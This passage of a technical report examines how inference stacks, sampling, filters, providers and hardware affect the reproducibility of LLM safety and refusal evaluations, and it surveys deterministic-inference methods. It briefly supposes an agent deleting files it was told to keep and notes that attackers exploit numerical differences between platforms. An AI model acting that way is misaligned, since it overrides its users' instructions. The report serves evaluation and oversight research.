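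Zhang and colleagues used the test to compare refusals by two models on the same 100 disguised requests. Seven verdicts differed, all in the same direction. Seven tosses of a fair coin all land the same way with probability 2/128, or 0.016. In another comparison, refusals fell from 99 to 94 percent between two stages of a model's training, with five verdicts changing. The probability was 0.06, so the fall was not significant at the usual 5 percent level. At least six verdicts must change to reach that level, even if all change in the same direction.

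The test requires the verdict on each item. Suppose one evaluator counts 48 harmful answers to 400 requests and another counts 60, a gap of 3 points. If 12 verdicts flipped, all towards compliance, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 0.0005. If 60 flipped, 36 one way and 24 the other, it is 0.155. Only the first case is strong evidence that the two stacks behave differently. Someone who has only the two totals must treat them as results from separate sets of requests, which gives a probability of 0.21 in both cases. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results for each item. Zhang and colleagues had not kept these results for their undisguised requests, so they had to use a cruder comparison for those requests.

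Evaluators can also run the test with less compute by leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran 12,032 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and found 5,604 that the model always got right or always got wrong. Removing them nearly halved the set, and the remaining questions still accounted for 86 to 89 percent of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. The shorter set is suitable only for comparing stacks, since its average score no longer represents the full test.

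### Too few items and random sampling

A score also depends on which requests the designers happened to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible ones. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 12 percent on 400 requests, the choice of requests produces a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 15 percent. If the second evaluator writes 400 new requests of the same kind, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, about three times what a 2 percent flip rate produces. If both evaluators use the same requests, the choice of requests cannot cause a gap between their scores, but both scores may still be far from the model's average on similar requests.

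The standard error is larger when test items resemble one another. For a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. A safety test that repeats each harmful request in several disguises has the same problem. The results for different versions of one request may also flip together, so √(d/n) understates the gap that rounding can explain.

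Sampling at a temperature above 0 also makes results vary between reruns. If rounding changes which token a random draw selects, the effect is much like that of drawing again, so rounding adds almost nothing to this variation unless the stack also shifts the probabilities in a consistent direction.

Sampling can cause much more variation than rounding does under greedy decoding. Kübler and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.3 so that about 20 percent of the marks would flip in each run. On 400 items, that flip rate gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the difference between two single runs. Averaging K runs on each side reduces it to √(d/(nK)), which is 0.7 points for ten runs, the same as for two single greedy runs when 2 percent of the marks flip. Averaging does not remove systematic differences. When Pape and colleagues repeated their GSM8K comparison at a temperature of 0.7,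 the gaps between engines were almost as large as under greedy decoding.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change what the test measures. If each of 100 requests has a 10 percent chance of getting a harmful answer at the temperature users get, sampling at that temperature would find about 10 harmful answers per run. Greedy decoding might find none, because refusing is the more likely response to every request.

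*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured two sources of variation for many pairs of models: the choice of questions and randomness in the models' answers. When two models answered the same questions, the randomness usually mattered more, so averaging several answers made comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a standard unpaired test to separate them. With paired results and averaging, 2 to 4 points were enough.

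Official guidance covers only part of this. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published advice for third-party evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document recommends choosing numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against cost, and running a power analysis, which calculates how small a difference a test can reliably detect. It does not cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results.

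A power analysis shows that detecting a given difference takes fewer questions when comparing two stacks than when comparing two models. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, an evaluator has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two models only if it is at least 13.2 points, or 7.5 points with ten answers per question. When one checkpoint runs on two stacks, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.8 · √(d/n), where d is the fraction of questions whose result flips between stacks and n is the number of questions. With 198 questions and 2 percent flips, this is 2.8 points.

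### Rare failures

Some behaviours matter even if they occur once in a hundred runs, such as an agent deleting files it was told to keep. If the chance per run is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour has a 1 percent chance of occurring in each run, an evaluator who makes 100 runs has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, chance of never seeing it, on any hardware. If two evaluators each make 100 runs, there is a 46 percent chance that one sees the behaviour and the other doesn't, even if their computers round identically. An evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If 100 runs produce no failure, the true rate could still be almost 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

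Small effects of the inference stack are almost impossible to detect when failures are this rare. If the chance of failure were 1 percent on one stack and 1.2 percent on another, evaluators would need about 43,000 runs on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating one prompt under greedy decoding does not help, because a stack that always performs the same operations gives the same answer every time.

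### Scores near a threshold

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform decisions such as whether a model is ready to deploy. These decisions may depend on a fixed pass mark, such as the 900 clean outputs in a sample of 1,000 that the Chinese standard requires. The table gives the approximate probability that a second tester would fail a model that the first had passed. Where both testers use the same prompts, it assumes that 2 percent of the results flip, in random directions.

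| First tester's clean outputs | Second tester fails it, same prompts | Second tester fails it, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 46% | 49% |
| 905 | 11% | 34% |
| 910 | 1% | 21% |
| 920 | Below 0.1% | 5% |

If two evaluators use the same prompts, rounding can change the decision only when the score is within about 10 outputs of the pass mark. A different selection of prompts can change it even when the score is twice as far from the mark. A regulator could reduce both risks by asking for more outputs when a score is close to the mark, provided the rule for doing so is set before the test begins.

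### An equivalence test for two stacks

As in the climate comparisons, finding no significant difference does not prove that two stacks agree. Kadadekar compared four types of safety training and found that their average flip rates differed by only 0.28 points, well within a margin of 3 points. Because the study had only 15 models, Kadadekar reports "no detectable association" instead of equivalence.

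Evaluators could adapt the climate modellers' protocol, which compared five simulations on each of two supercomputers, and add a margin so that the test can also confirm agreement:

1. Before testing, choose the largest gap that would not affect the decision, for example 2 points.
2. Run the same items several times on each stack, with the normal variation in batches, seeds and judge verdicts.
3. For each item, subtract the share of harmful answers on the first stack from the share on the second. The average of these differences is the gap, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error.
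4. Calculate a 90 percent interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

The stacks are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin, and different if the whole interval lies beyond it on one side. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the evaluators need more data. The interval is 90 percent instead of 95 because this keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to at most 5 percent.

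Suppose two evaluators run 400 requests five times on each stack, and 2 percent of the verdicts flip at random between any two runs. The standard error is √(0.02 / (400 × 5)), or 0.32 points, so the interval extends 0.52 points either way. With a margin of 2 points, the possible results include:

| Gap (points) | 90 percent interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.23 to 1.27 | Equivalent |
| 1.8 | 1.28 to 2.32 | Undecided |
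| 4.0 | 3.48 to 4.52 | Different |

The first interval excludes zero, so there is probably a real difference between the stacks, but it is too small to affect the decision.

Repeated runs help only if the flips vary from run to run. If each stack always gives the same answers and the two disagree on 2 percent of the requests, five runs contain no more information than one. The standard error is then 0.71 points, and only more requests can reduce it. The calculation in step 3 gives this larger value without adjustment.

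The number of items also limits how narrow the margin can be. Evaluators need a margin of about 2.9 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that two identical stacks are equivalent. For a single run of 100 requests in which 4 percent of results flip, that is almost 6 points. Many jailbreak tests have about 100 requests, so one run on each stack could not establish that two evaluators' attack success rates agree to within 2 or 3 points.

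## What outside evaluators can see and hold fixed

An equivalence test is most useful when the evaluators know what each stack consists of. People who test a deployed model over the internet usually don't have this information. They can repeat a prompt as often as they like, but they can't find out which chip processed it, how many other requests were in the batch, or whether someone updated the engine between runs.

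### Three kinds of access

How much an evaluator can hold fixed depends on who runs the model. In January 2026, Pape and colleagues surveyed 200 inference engines and services and sorted them by how much control they give the user. Of these, 121 are self-hosted engines such as vLLM, which users install to run downloaded weights. Another 51 are managed platforms, where a company runs the model on its own machines and users send it requests. The other 28 are routers, which forward each request to one of several providers.

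The source code is public for 120 of the self-hosted engines but for none of the managed platforms. Twelve routers also have public code, so a user can read how they choose a provider but not what the provider then does with the request. The survey covered services for open-weight models. A developer's own service for a closed model, such as Claude, gives outsiders about as much control as a managed platform.

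| What can change | Downloaded weights | Hosted service | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Evaluator has the files | Company can replace or compress them | Can differ between providers |
| Number format | Evaluator chooses | Company chooses | Can differ between providers |
| Engine and libraries | Evaluator chooses the versions | Company can update them at any time | Can differ between providers |
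| Processor | Evaluator chooses from what is available | Can differ between requests | Can differ between requests |
| Batch | Evaluator controls it | Depends on other customers | Depends on other customers |
| Chat template and system prompt | Evaluator can read and save them | Company can add text | Provider or router can add text |
| Filters | None unless the evaluator adds them | Company can block requests or answers | Provider or router can block requests or answers |
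| Temperature and length limit | Evaluator sets them | Evaluator asks for them, if the service allows it | Support can differ between providers |

### Downloaded weights

An evaluator who downloads the weights can publish a checksum of the files, and a second evaluator can use it to confirm that both have the same checkpoint. They can also compare the token IDs they gave the model, agree on a batch size and share a container image. Hardware is harder to match, because few evaluators have access to every type of GPU.

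Of the 121 self-hosted engines, 43 had received no updates to their main code for six months. An evaluator can keep a copy of an abandoned engine, but the copy may not run on GPUs released later.

Evaluators who test downloaded weights may learn little about a product that uses them, even if they control the test perfectly. The company behind the product may have compressed the weights, added a system prompt or put a filter in front of the model. Developers may also train a model for safety with one engine and serve it with another, on which it behaves differently. Pape and colleagues call this a "deployment gap". Security researchers have shown that attackers can exploit numerical differences between platforms.

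The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to test models under conditions as close to real use as is practical. This can conflict with holding everything fixed. For example, a batch size of one makes two evaluators' results easier to compare, but busy services process requests in larger batches. Evaluators should copy another evaluator's stack to check that evaluator's result, but test the product itself to predict what users will see.

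### One model with two sets of safeguards

A hosted service often includes filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and can block them. An outside evaluator then measures the model and the filters together.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model, released in September. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. An outsider who repeated them on Fable 5.1 might see more blocked requests, even though the weights are the same.

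A company's filter can change a score much more than rounding does. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 48 of 400 requests, an attack success rate of 12 percent, and the company adds a filter to its service that blocks 30 of the 48. An evaluator who tests the downloaded weights will report 12 percent, and one who tests the service will report 18 out of 400, or 4.5 percent. Both scores are correct because the evaluators tested different systems, one without the filter and one with it.

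Filters can also block harmless requests, and companies adjust them from one release to the next. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but to trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. An evaluator who compared the three models' refusal rates without identifying which requests the filters blocked could mistake a change in the filter for a change in the model's training.

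If the service marks blocked requests, evaluators can separate them from the model's own refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It distinguishes refusals by the API, the interface through which customers send requests, from refusals by the model itself. A second evaluator with only the model's weights could then try to reproduce the model's refusals and exclude the API's.

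### Faults that only the company can trace

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025).

| Fault | Models | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for the wrong context window received some requests | Sonnet 4 | 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
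| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault affected the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The second and third faults occurred on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The faults caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

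If an evaluator had run a safety test of 400 requests on Sonnet 4 during the worst hour of the first fault, about 64 requests would have gone to the wrong servers at the average rate. If one in four of those had received a different verdict, 16 verdicts would have changed, compared with about 8 between two normal runs with a flip rate of 2 percent. The 16 changes might also have favoured one direction instead of cancelling out.

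*A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the compiler fault to a problem with rounding. When Claude chooses a token, the engine collects the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, then draws one at random. The model calculated these probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32. Mixing the two formats occasionally made the engine drop the most probable token, even at temperature 0. Anthropic discovered this in December 2024 and added a workaround. The fault in August 2025 was in the compiler's approximate top-k operation, a fast way of finding the most likely tokens.

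A fault like this can change refusals that ordinary rounding would not. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 99 percent, no other word is close enough for rounding to change the choice. But if the engine drops that word, it has to choose from the words that share the remaining 1 percent, and the answer may begin quite differently.

Anthropic rolled back the change that had exposed the compiler fault, for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on that model. It also replaced the approximate operation with an exact one that uses higher precision. The fault did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms. Two evaluators who tested Haiku 3.5 on the same day could therefore have got different results if they had bought access from different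 companies.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident notice, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. It linked to the full explanation on 17 September, 23 days after the misconfigured servers began to corrupt answers. Evaluators who publish the date and time of each request let readers check old results against such notices.

Anthropic said it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Demand still changes batch sizes, and therefore rounding, but this doesn't necessarily make the answers worse.

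An outsider can detect a large fault by sending a fixed set of control requests before and after the main test. If 2 percent of verdicts normally flip between runs, about 8 of 400 control verdicts should differ, and more than about 14 would be unusual. A count of 30 would suggest that the service had changed, but would not identify the change. The comparison would miss a fault that was present throughout both runs or that affected only a few requests.

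### When a request can go to several providers

A model's name, the prompt and the temperature are not enough to fix a hosted model's verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives an example from its study of judge models, which could either pick a side or report that the evidence was conflicting. The main experiment sent all requests for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through the same serving route. To get the model's token probabilities, which that route didn't provide, the study later ran the same cases through another one. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, and both runs used greedy decoding.

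The two routes gave different verdicts in 62 of 279 cases, or 22 percent. For comparison, the less consistent of the two GPT-4 "mini" judges described earlier changed 7.9 percent of its verdicts between repeated runs at temperature 0. The tasks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

For 147 of the cases, the correct verdict was that the evidence conflicted. The judge wrongly picked a side in 48.3 percent of these on the first route and 38.8 percent on the second. The researchers do not claim that the two rates differ, because their confidence intervals overlap. But both runs used the same cases, so a paired comparison is more sensitive. The judge picked a side on the first route and answered "conflicting" on the second in 28 cases, and did the reverse in 5. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 times in 100,000. The two routes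 therefore almost certainly differed systematically.

The cause is unknown. The providers might have used different engines, number formats or default settings, or wrapped the same prompt in different chat templates. A safety evaluator who used this judge through a router could have received verdicts from both providers without knowing it.

Recording the provider of every answer would at least reveal such a mixture. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, includes a checklist of what researchers should publish with their results: the provider, model variant, measurement period, context limit, input and output token counts, and whether each request was completed or retried. In a safety test, a retry may reach another provider or pass a filter that blocked the first attempt. A judge may label an incomplete answer harmless if it stops before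 the harmful part. The checklist doesn't include the GPU or the engine version, which customers usually can't see.

For an open-weight model, an evaluator can also check whether a provider appears to serve the published weights. The evaluator runs the downloaded model, sends the provider the same prompts and compares how often each answer occurs. Suppose the downloaded model begins its answer to some question with "yes" half the time at temperature 1. With 1,000 draws from each source, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of:

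√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.022

The evaluator then has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points. A one-step change in BF16 scores can shift a probability of 50 percent by about 3 points, which this test would usually miss. A gap of 15 points would be much too large to come from such a change and would suggest compressed weights, a hidden system prompt or a different template. Using many prompts makes the check more sensitive, but the check still can't distinguish between these causes.

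A closed model has no public copy, so nobody outside the developer can check the service against one. Outsiders can only compare the service's outputs at different times, or compare them with outputs from the same model on another company's platform.

### What published studies leave out

Even researchers who control the whole stack often don't describe it. Pape and colleagues analysed about 35,000 machine-learning publications to see how often they reported the setup used to run models. Of 9,018 papers that ran models locally, 2,257 came without code, and only 36 percent of those named the inference engine. Readers of the other 1,440 or so would have to ask the researchers which engine they used.

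Publishing code solves only part of the problem. About 63 percent of the GitHub repositories in the survey specified a software environment. For the rest, a second researcher must guess the library versions. Even an environment file usually leaves out the GPU model and the batch size.

Studies of hosted models can be harder to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 85 articles from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. It found that 69 used OpenAI's services, and only five of those were fit for an attempt at reproduction. One of the five, a study of how well models translate code between programming languages, did not state the exact model version in the article or the accompanying files.

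A missing version often can't be recovered, because a company can give the same name to a new model and withdraw the old one. With downloaded weights, a later researcher can at least try each version available at the time. Neither survey was specific to safety tests, and safety researchers may report more or less than others. But they have an extra reason to omit details, because some of their prompts could help people misuse a model.

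### What rules and guidance ask for

The EU's Code of Practice is the most demanding of the current texts. Its safety and security chapter requires developers' model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it) and external validity (the results also apply outside the test). However, any documentation of the computing environment goes to the EU's AI Office, so an independent evaluator may never see it.

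American guidance is voluntary and less settled. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST AI 800-2 is mainly about measuring capabilities, but many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. In July, the international network's advice to third-party evaluators still referred to this first draft.

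Under that advice, evaluators should always grade answers with the same criteria and judge, but how strictly they should standardise prompts and inference settings depends on the purpose, because one prompt may not bring out the best performance of every model. This is sensible for comparing different models, but when two evaluators test the same checkpoint, their prompts and inference settings need to match too. The gpt-oss-120b example also shows that evaluators who name the same judge model may grade differently if they run it on different services.

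ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a contribution to the network's work, lists what evaluators should report: the model version, the temperature, the system and user prompts, and any other settings that could affect the results. For a judge model, it lists the version and the prompt. It doesn't mention the engine, the number format or the hardware, though the phrase about other settings could cover them. An evaluator who reported only the named items could satisfy the guidance and still omit the default settings in Ollama that lowered one model's mathematics score by more than 16 points.

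The Canadian guidance also asks for confidence intervals. In its example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks has a 95 percent interval from 74 to 89 percent. The interval accounts only for the choice of tasks, not for a change of engine or provider, so a second evaluator's score could fall outside it even on the same tasks.

ISED Canada advises evaluators to withhold datasets that could help someone build a weapon, and jailbreak methods that attackers could use as instructions. Evaluators can share these with trusted parties, such as the developer or a government institute, but nobody else can then reproduce the full test. Even when evaluators have to keep the prompts secret, they can usually publish the description of the stack, because an engine's name and version seldom help an attacker write a dangerous prompt.

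In November 2026, Anthropic issued recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, and explained that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Such a claim compares two scores, often from tests run months apart. If the engine, the filters or the judge changed in the meantime, the difference between the scores includes the effect of those changes. The developer can isolate that effect by rerunning the old model on the current stack, but an outsider can do this only while the company still offers the old model.

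The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it. Outside evaluators therefore couldn't follow the framework or tell whether it required testers to record the computing environment.

### Evaluators inside the company

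Developers could show outside evaluators much more than a customer sees. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give them permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began receiving access similar to an employee's in October. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

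If this access includes the systems that serve the model, an evaluator inside the company could answer many questions that a customer can't. The evaluator could look up the engine version and chip type, check that the tested weights are the ones customers receive, and run the same requests with and without the filters. After an incident, the evaluator could replay a logged request on the same kind of server.

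Nobody has yet settled whether evaluators will get this information. Anthropic also works with the consulting company Accenture, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomes the arrangement in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims.

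This approach would suit questions about the stack. An evaluator with access could confirm or refute "the refusal rate differs by less than 2 points between the chips we use," but "our safety evaluations are reproducible" is too vague to check. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point. An evaluator who can access the servers but never runs a comparison on them knows no more about the stack's effect than a customer does.

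*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that critics also question whether evaluators are independent enough and whether the science of evaluation is ready for the task. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years.

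Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, such as information about its computing resources, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator might therefore know exactly which hardware and settings produced a score but be unable to publish them. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's conclusion, and a second evaluator without the same access could not repeat the test.

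An evaluator who works on the company's servers is also exposed to faults in those servers. If Anthropic and an embedded evaluator had both tested Sonnet 4 on the misconfigured TPU servers in August 2025, their results might have agreed and both been wrong. The evaluator could reduce this risk by running the same requests on TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Trainium chips and comparing the verdicts item by item.

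## Methods that force identical results, and what they cost

An evaluator who controls the inference stack can remove some rounding differences instead of just measuring them. Some methods produce the same sum whatever the order of addition, and others make every machine add in the same order. Scientific programmers developed both approaches before anyone applied them to language models.

### Sums that do not depend on order

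James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen of the University of California, Berkeley, published a method in 2013 for adding floating-point numbers so that the total is the same in any order. It became the basis of ReproBLAS, a library of reproducible sums and matrix operations. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the digit positions into fixed bins.
2. Cut each number at the bin boundaries, which loses nothing.
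3. Add up the pieces in each bin separately. They are all whole multiples of the same unit, and the bin has spare digits for the total, so these additions are exact.
4. Keep only the top few bins, starting from the one that holds the largest number's leading digits.
5. Add the bin totals together in a fixed order, rounding as usual.

Take the numbers 1230, 23.4 and −1230 on a computer with three significant digits. Ordinary addition gives 20 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, because 1253.4 rounds to 1250. It gives 23.4 if the two large numbers cancel first. With bins for hundreds, units and hundredths, the pieces are:

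| Number | Hundreds | Units | Hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1230 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| 23.4 | 0 | 23 | 40 |
| −1230 | −12 | −30 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 23 | 40 |

The total is 23.4 in every order. On real hardware, the method gives the same bits for any number of processors, as long as each one follows IEEE 754 and rounds to nearest. A 2020 version by Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen needs about nine floating-point operations and three bitwise operations per number, compared with one addition for an ordinary sum. ReproBLAS's developers reported that a reproducible sum took about four times as long as an ordinary one on a single core, but less than 20 percent longer on more than 512 processors, which spend much of their time communicating.

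### Intel's reproducibility mode and CRlibm

Intel's Math Kernel Library, which many scientific programs use for matrix operations, normally runs the fastest code for the processor it is on. In its conditional numerical reproducibility mode, the user names an instruction set, such as AVX2, and the library uses the code for that set even on a newer chip. The results are identical from run to run and on every Intel processor that supports the instruction set, provided the number of threads stays the same. With a stricter setting, some functions give identical results even when the number of threads changes. For processors from other manufacturers, Intel offers a "compatible" setting that avoids the approximate 1/x and 1/√x instructions, which differ between Intel and AMD.

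The slowdown depends on the instruction set. AVX2 handles half as many numbers per instruction as AVX-512, so a program that only does arithmetic could take about twice as long. The compatible setting handles a quarter as many as AVX-512 and can't use FMA, so the same program could take about eight times as long. Most programs also spend time moving data, so they slow down less.

CRlibm, a math library from a research group in Lyon, returns the correctly rounded value of functions such as exp, log and sine in double precision. It first calculates a result with a few more digits than it needs. If that result is too close to a midpoint to round safely, it calculates again with many more digits. If the second calculation takes ten times as long but only 1 call in 1,000 needs it, the average call takes 1 percent longer, although a program that must meet a deadline has to allow for the slow case.

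The particle-physics laboratory CERN used CRlibm in LHC@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulated particles circling the Large Hadron Collider. Over hundreds of thousands of turns, a difference in the last digit can decide whether a simulated particle stays in the beam. The project sent each job to more than one volunteer and compared the results, so computers that were working correctly could fail the comparison because their math libraries differed. With CRlibm, Intel and AMD machines running Windows or Linux could return identical bits. The programmers also had to control how the compiler ordered and rounded the rest of the arithmetic, because CRlibm guarantees only the results of its own functions.

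Language models spend most of their time computing sums of products, so using nine operations for each addition would make them much slower. Their engineers have therefore mostly tried to add numbers in the same order every time.

### Batch-invariant kernels

The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share the GPU. For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to compile one kernel configuration and use it for every batch size, which made the operation about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's library. Attention is harder because a kernel has to split the work on a long text to keep the GPU busy. Standard kernels set the number of pieces based on the load, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250 or two of 500. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three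 pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In a test with 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, standard vLLM finished in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. SGLang's developers then built the deterministic kernels into their engine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode made requests take 34 percent longer on average with the two faster attention backends. In one of theSGLang tests, the normal mode produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced one.

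Other studies measured larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36 percent when they submitted all requests at once. With 18 requests arriving per second, the median waiting time rose from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds. *CoRun*, which tested much larger models, reports losses of up to 74 percent. In one decoding step for 32 requests, batch-invariant kernels took 88.4 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard kernels.

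Hardware support for batch invariance has widened quickly. vLLM's version at first required an H100 or a newer Nvidia chip. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta but now also runs on the A100 generation, AMD's Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs, and its developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3. A version of vLLM for Huawei's Ascend chips also has it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists options for the same four manufacturers. Even with these features turned on, an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip can give different answers.

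Evaluators should check the feature on their own model before relying on it. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that with vLLM's initial version of the feature, the results of every small model tested still depended on the batch. The paper did not test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed success.

Both engines can also make random sampling repeatable. SGLang calculates the random numbers for each choice from a seed, so its sampling no longer depends on the other requests in the batch. An evaluator could ask the same question with seeds 1 to 5, get five different answers, and publish the seeds so that someone with the same stack can reproduce all five.

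### Standard kernels with a controlled batch

Most standard kernels give a request the same result in any position within a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. The CoRun system relies on this. It processes each prompt alone, then fills every decoding batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries. Because it can still use the fast standard kernels, the decoding step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. The guarantee covers changes in the other requests, but not a different GPU, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs.

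LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, corrects inconsistent tokens after the engine generates them. The engine generates a few dozen tokens in ordinary, changing batches, then replays them in a batch of fixed size, where the kernels always add numbers in the same order. If the tokens match, the engine releases them to the user. If one differs, the engine keeps the replay's token, discards everything after it and continues from there. The engine also replaces the intermediate results it saved during the first pass, since rounding differences in them could affect later tokens.

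Replaying 32 tokens at a time meant generating 6.8 percent more tokens than users received, compared with 46 percent more when replaying 256 at a time. But short replays use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

A user can ask LLM-42 to do this checking on a single request, while SGLang's deterministic mode slows the whole batch. When 1 of 11 simultaneous requests had to be deterministic, SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 produced 911. A company could therefore use LLM-42 to give evaluators repeatable answers without slowing the service much for everyone else.

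Neither system lets the number of GPUs change. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds this by always combining partial sums in the same tree:

((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

One GPU can calculate the whole expression, two can calculate half each, and four can calculate one inner pair each. The grouping never changes, so the total is bitwise identical.

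Identical results are harder to get across different types of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose customers can have an answer checked by someone else. The service avoids the problem by requiring everyone who runs or checks a language model to use the same GPU model. The paper attributes differences between GPU generations mainly to software scheduling. The tensor core tests described earlier partly contradict this, since they found that the arithmetic differs too.

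### LayerCast makes disagreement rare

Yuan and colleagues tried to make rounding errors too small to matter. Running a model entirely in FP32 mostly achieves this, but they report that it takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed between configurations.

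LayerCast does not fix the order of addition, so the text can still differ between chips when the top two tokens have almost identical scores. Cooper and colleagues compared LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with three models and four benchmarks. All the answers matched in seven of the twelve combinations, and up to 0.51 percent differed in the other five. LayerCast also saves no time over FP32 when reading weights, because it writes a full FP32 copy of each matrix to the GPU's memory and then reads that copy.

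### ReproFuse's four rules

Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse to fix the order of addition as well. It replaces the kernels for a model's linear layers, which multiply by the weight matrices and do most of the arithmetic. It keeps the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 inside the kernel, which halves the amount of data the GPU has to read. Four rules make the operations depend only on the shape of the matrices:

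| Rule | Measured effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Use only IEEE multiply-add instructions, never tensor cores | Typically 2.4 times as slow as TF32 tensor cores in decoding and 5.6 times in prefill |
| Let the matrix shape determine the kernel settings, with no autotuning | Typically 1.4 percent slower than the best settings, 22 percent at worst |
| Let the length of a sum determine how many pieces it has, and add the pieces in a fixed order | Typically 4 percent faster than atomic additions |
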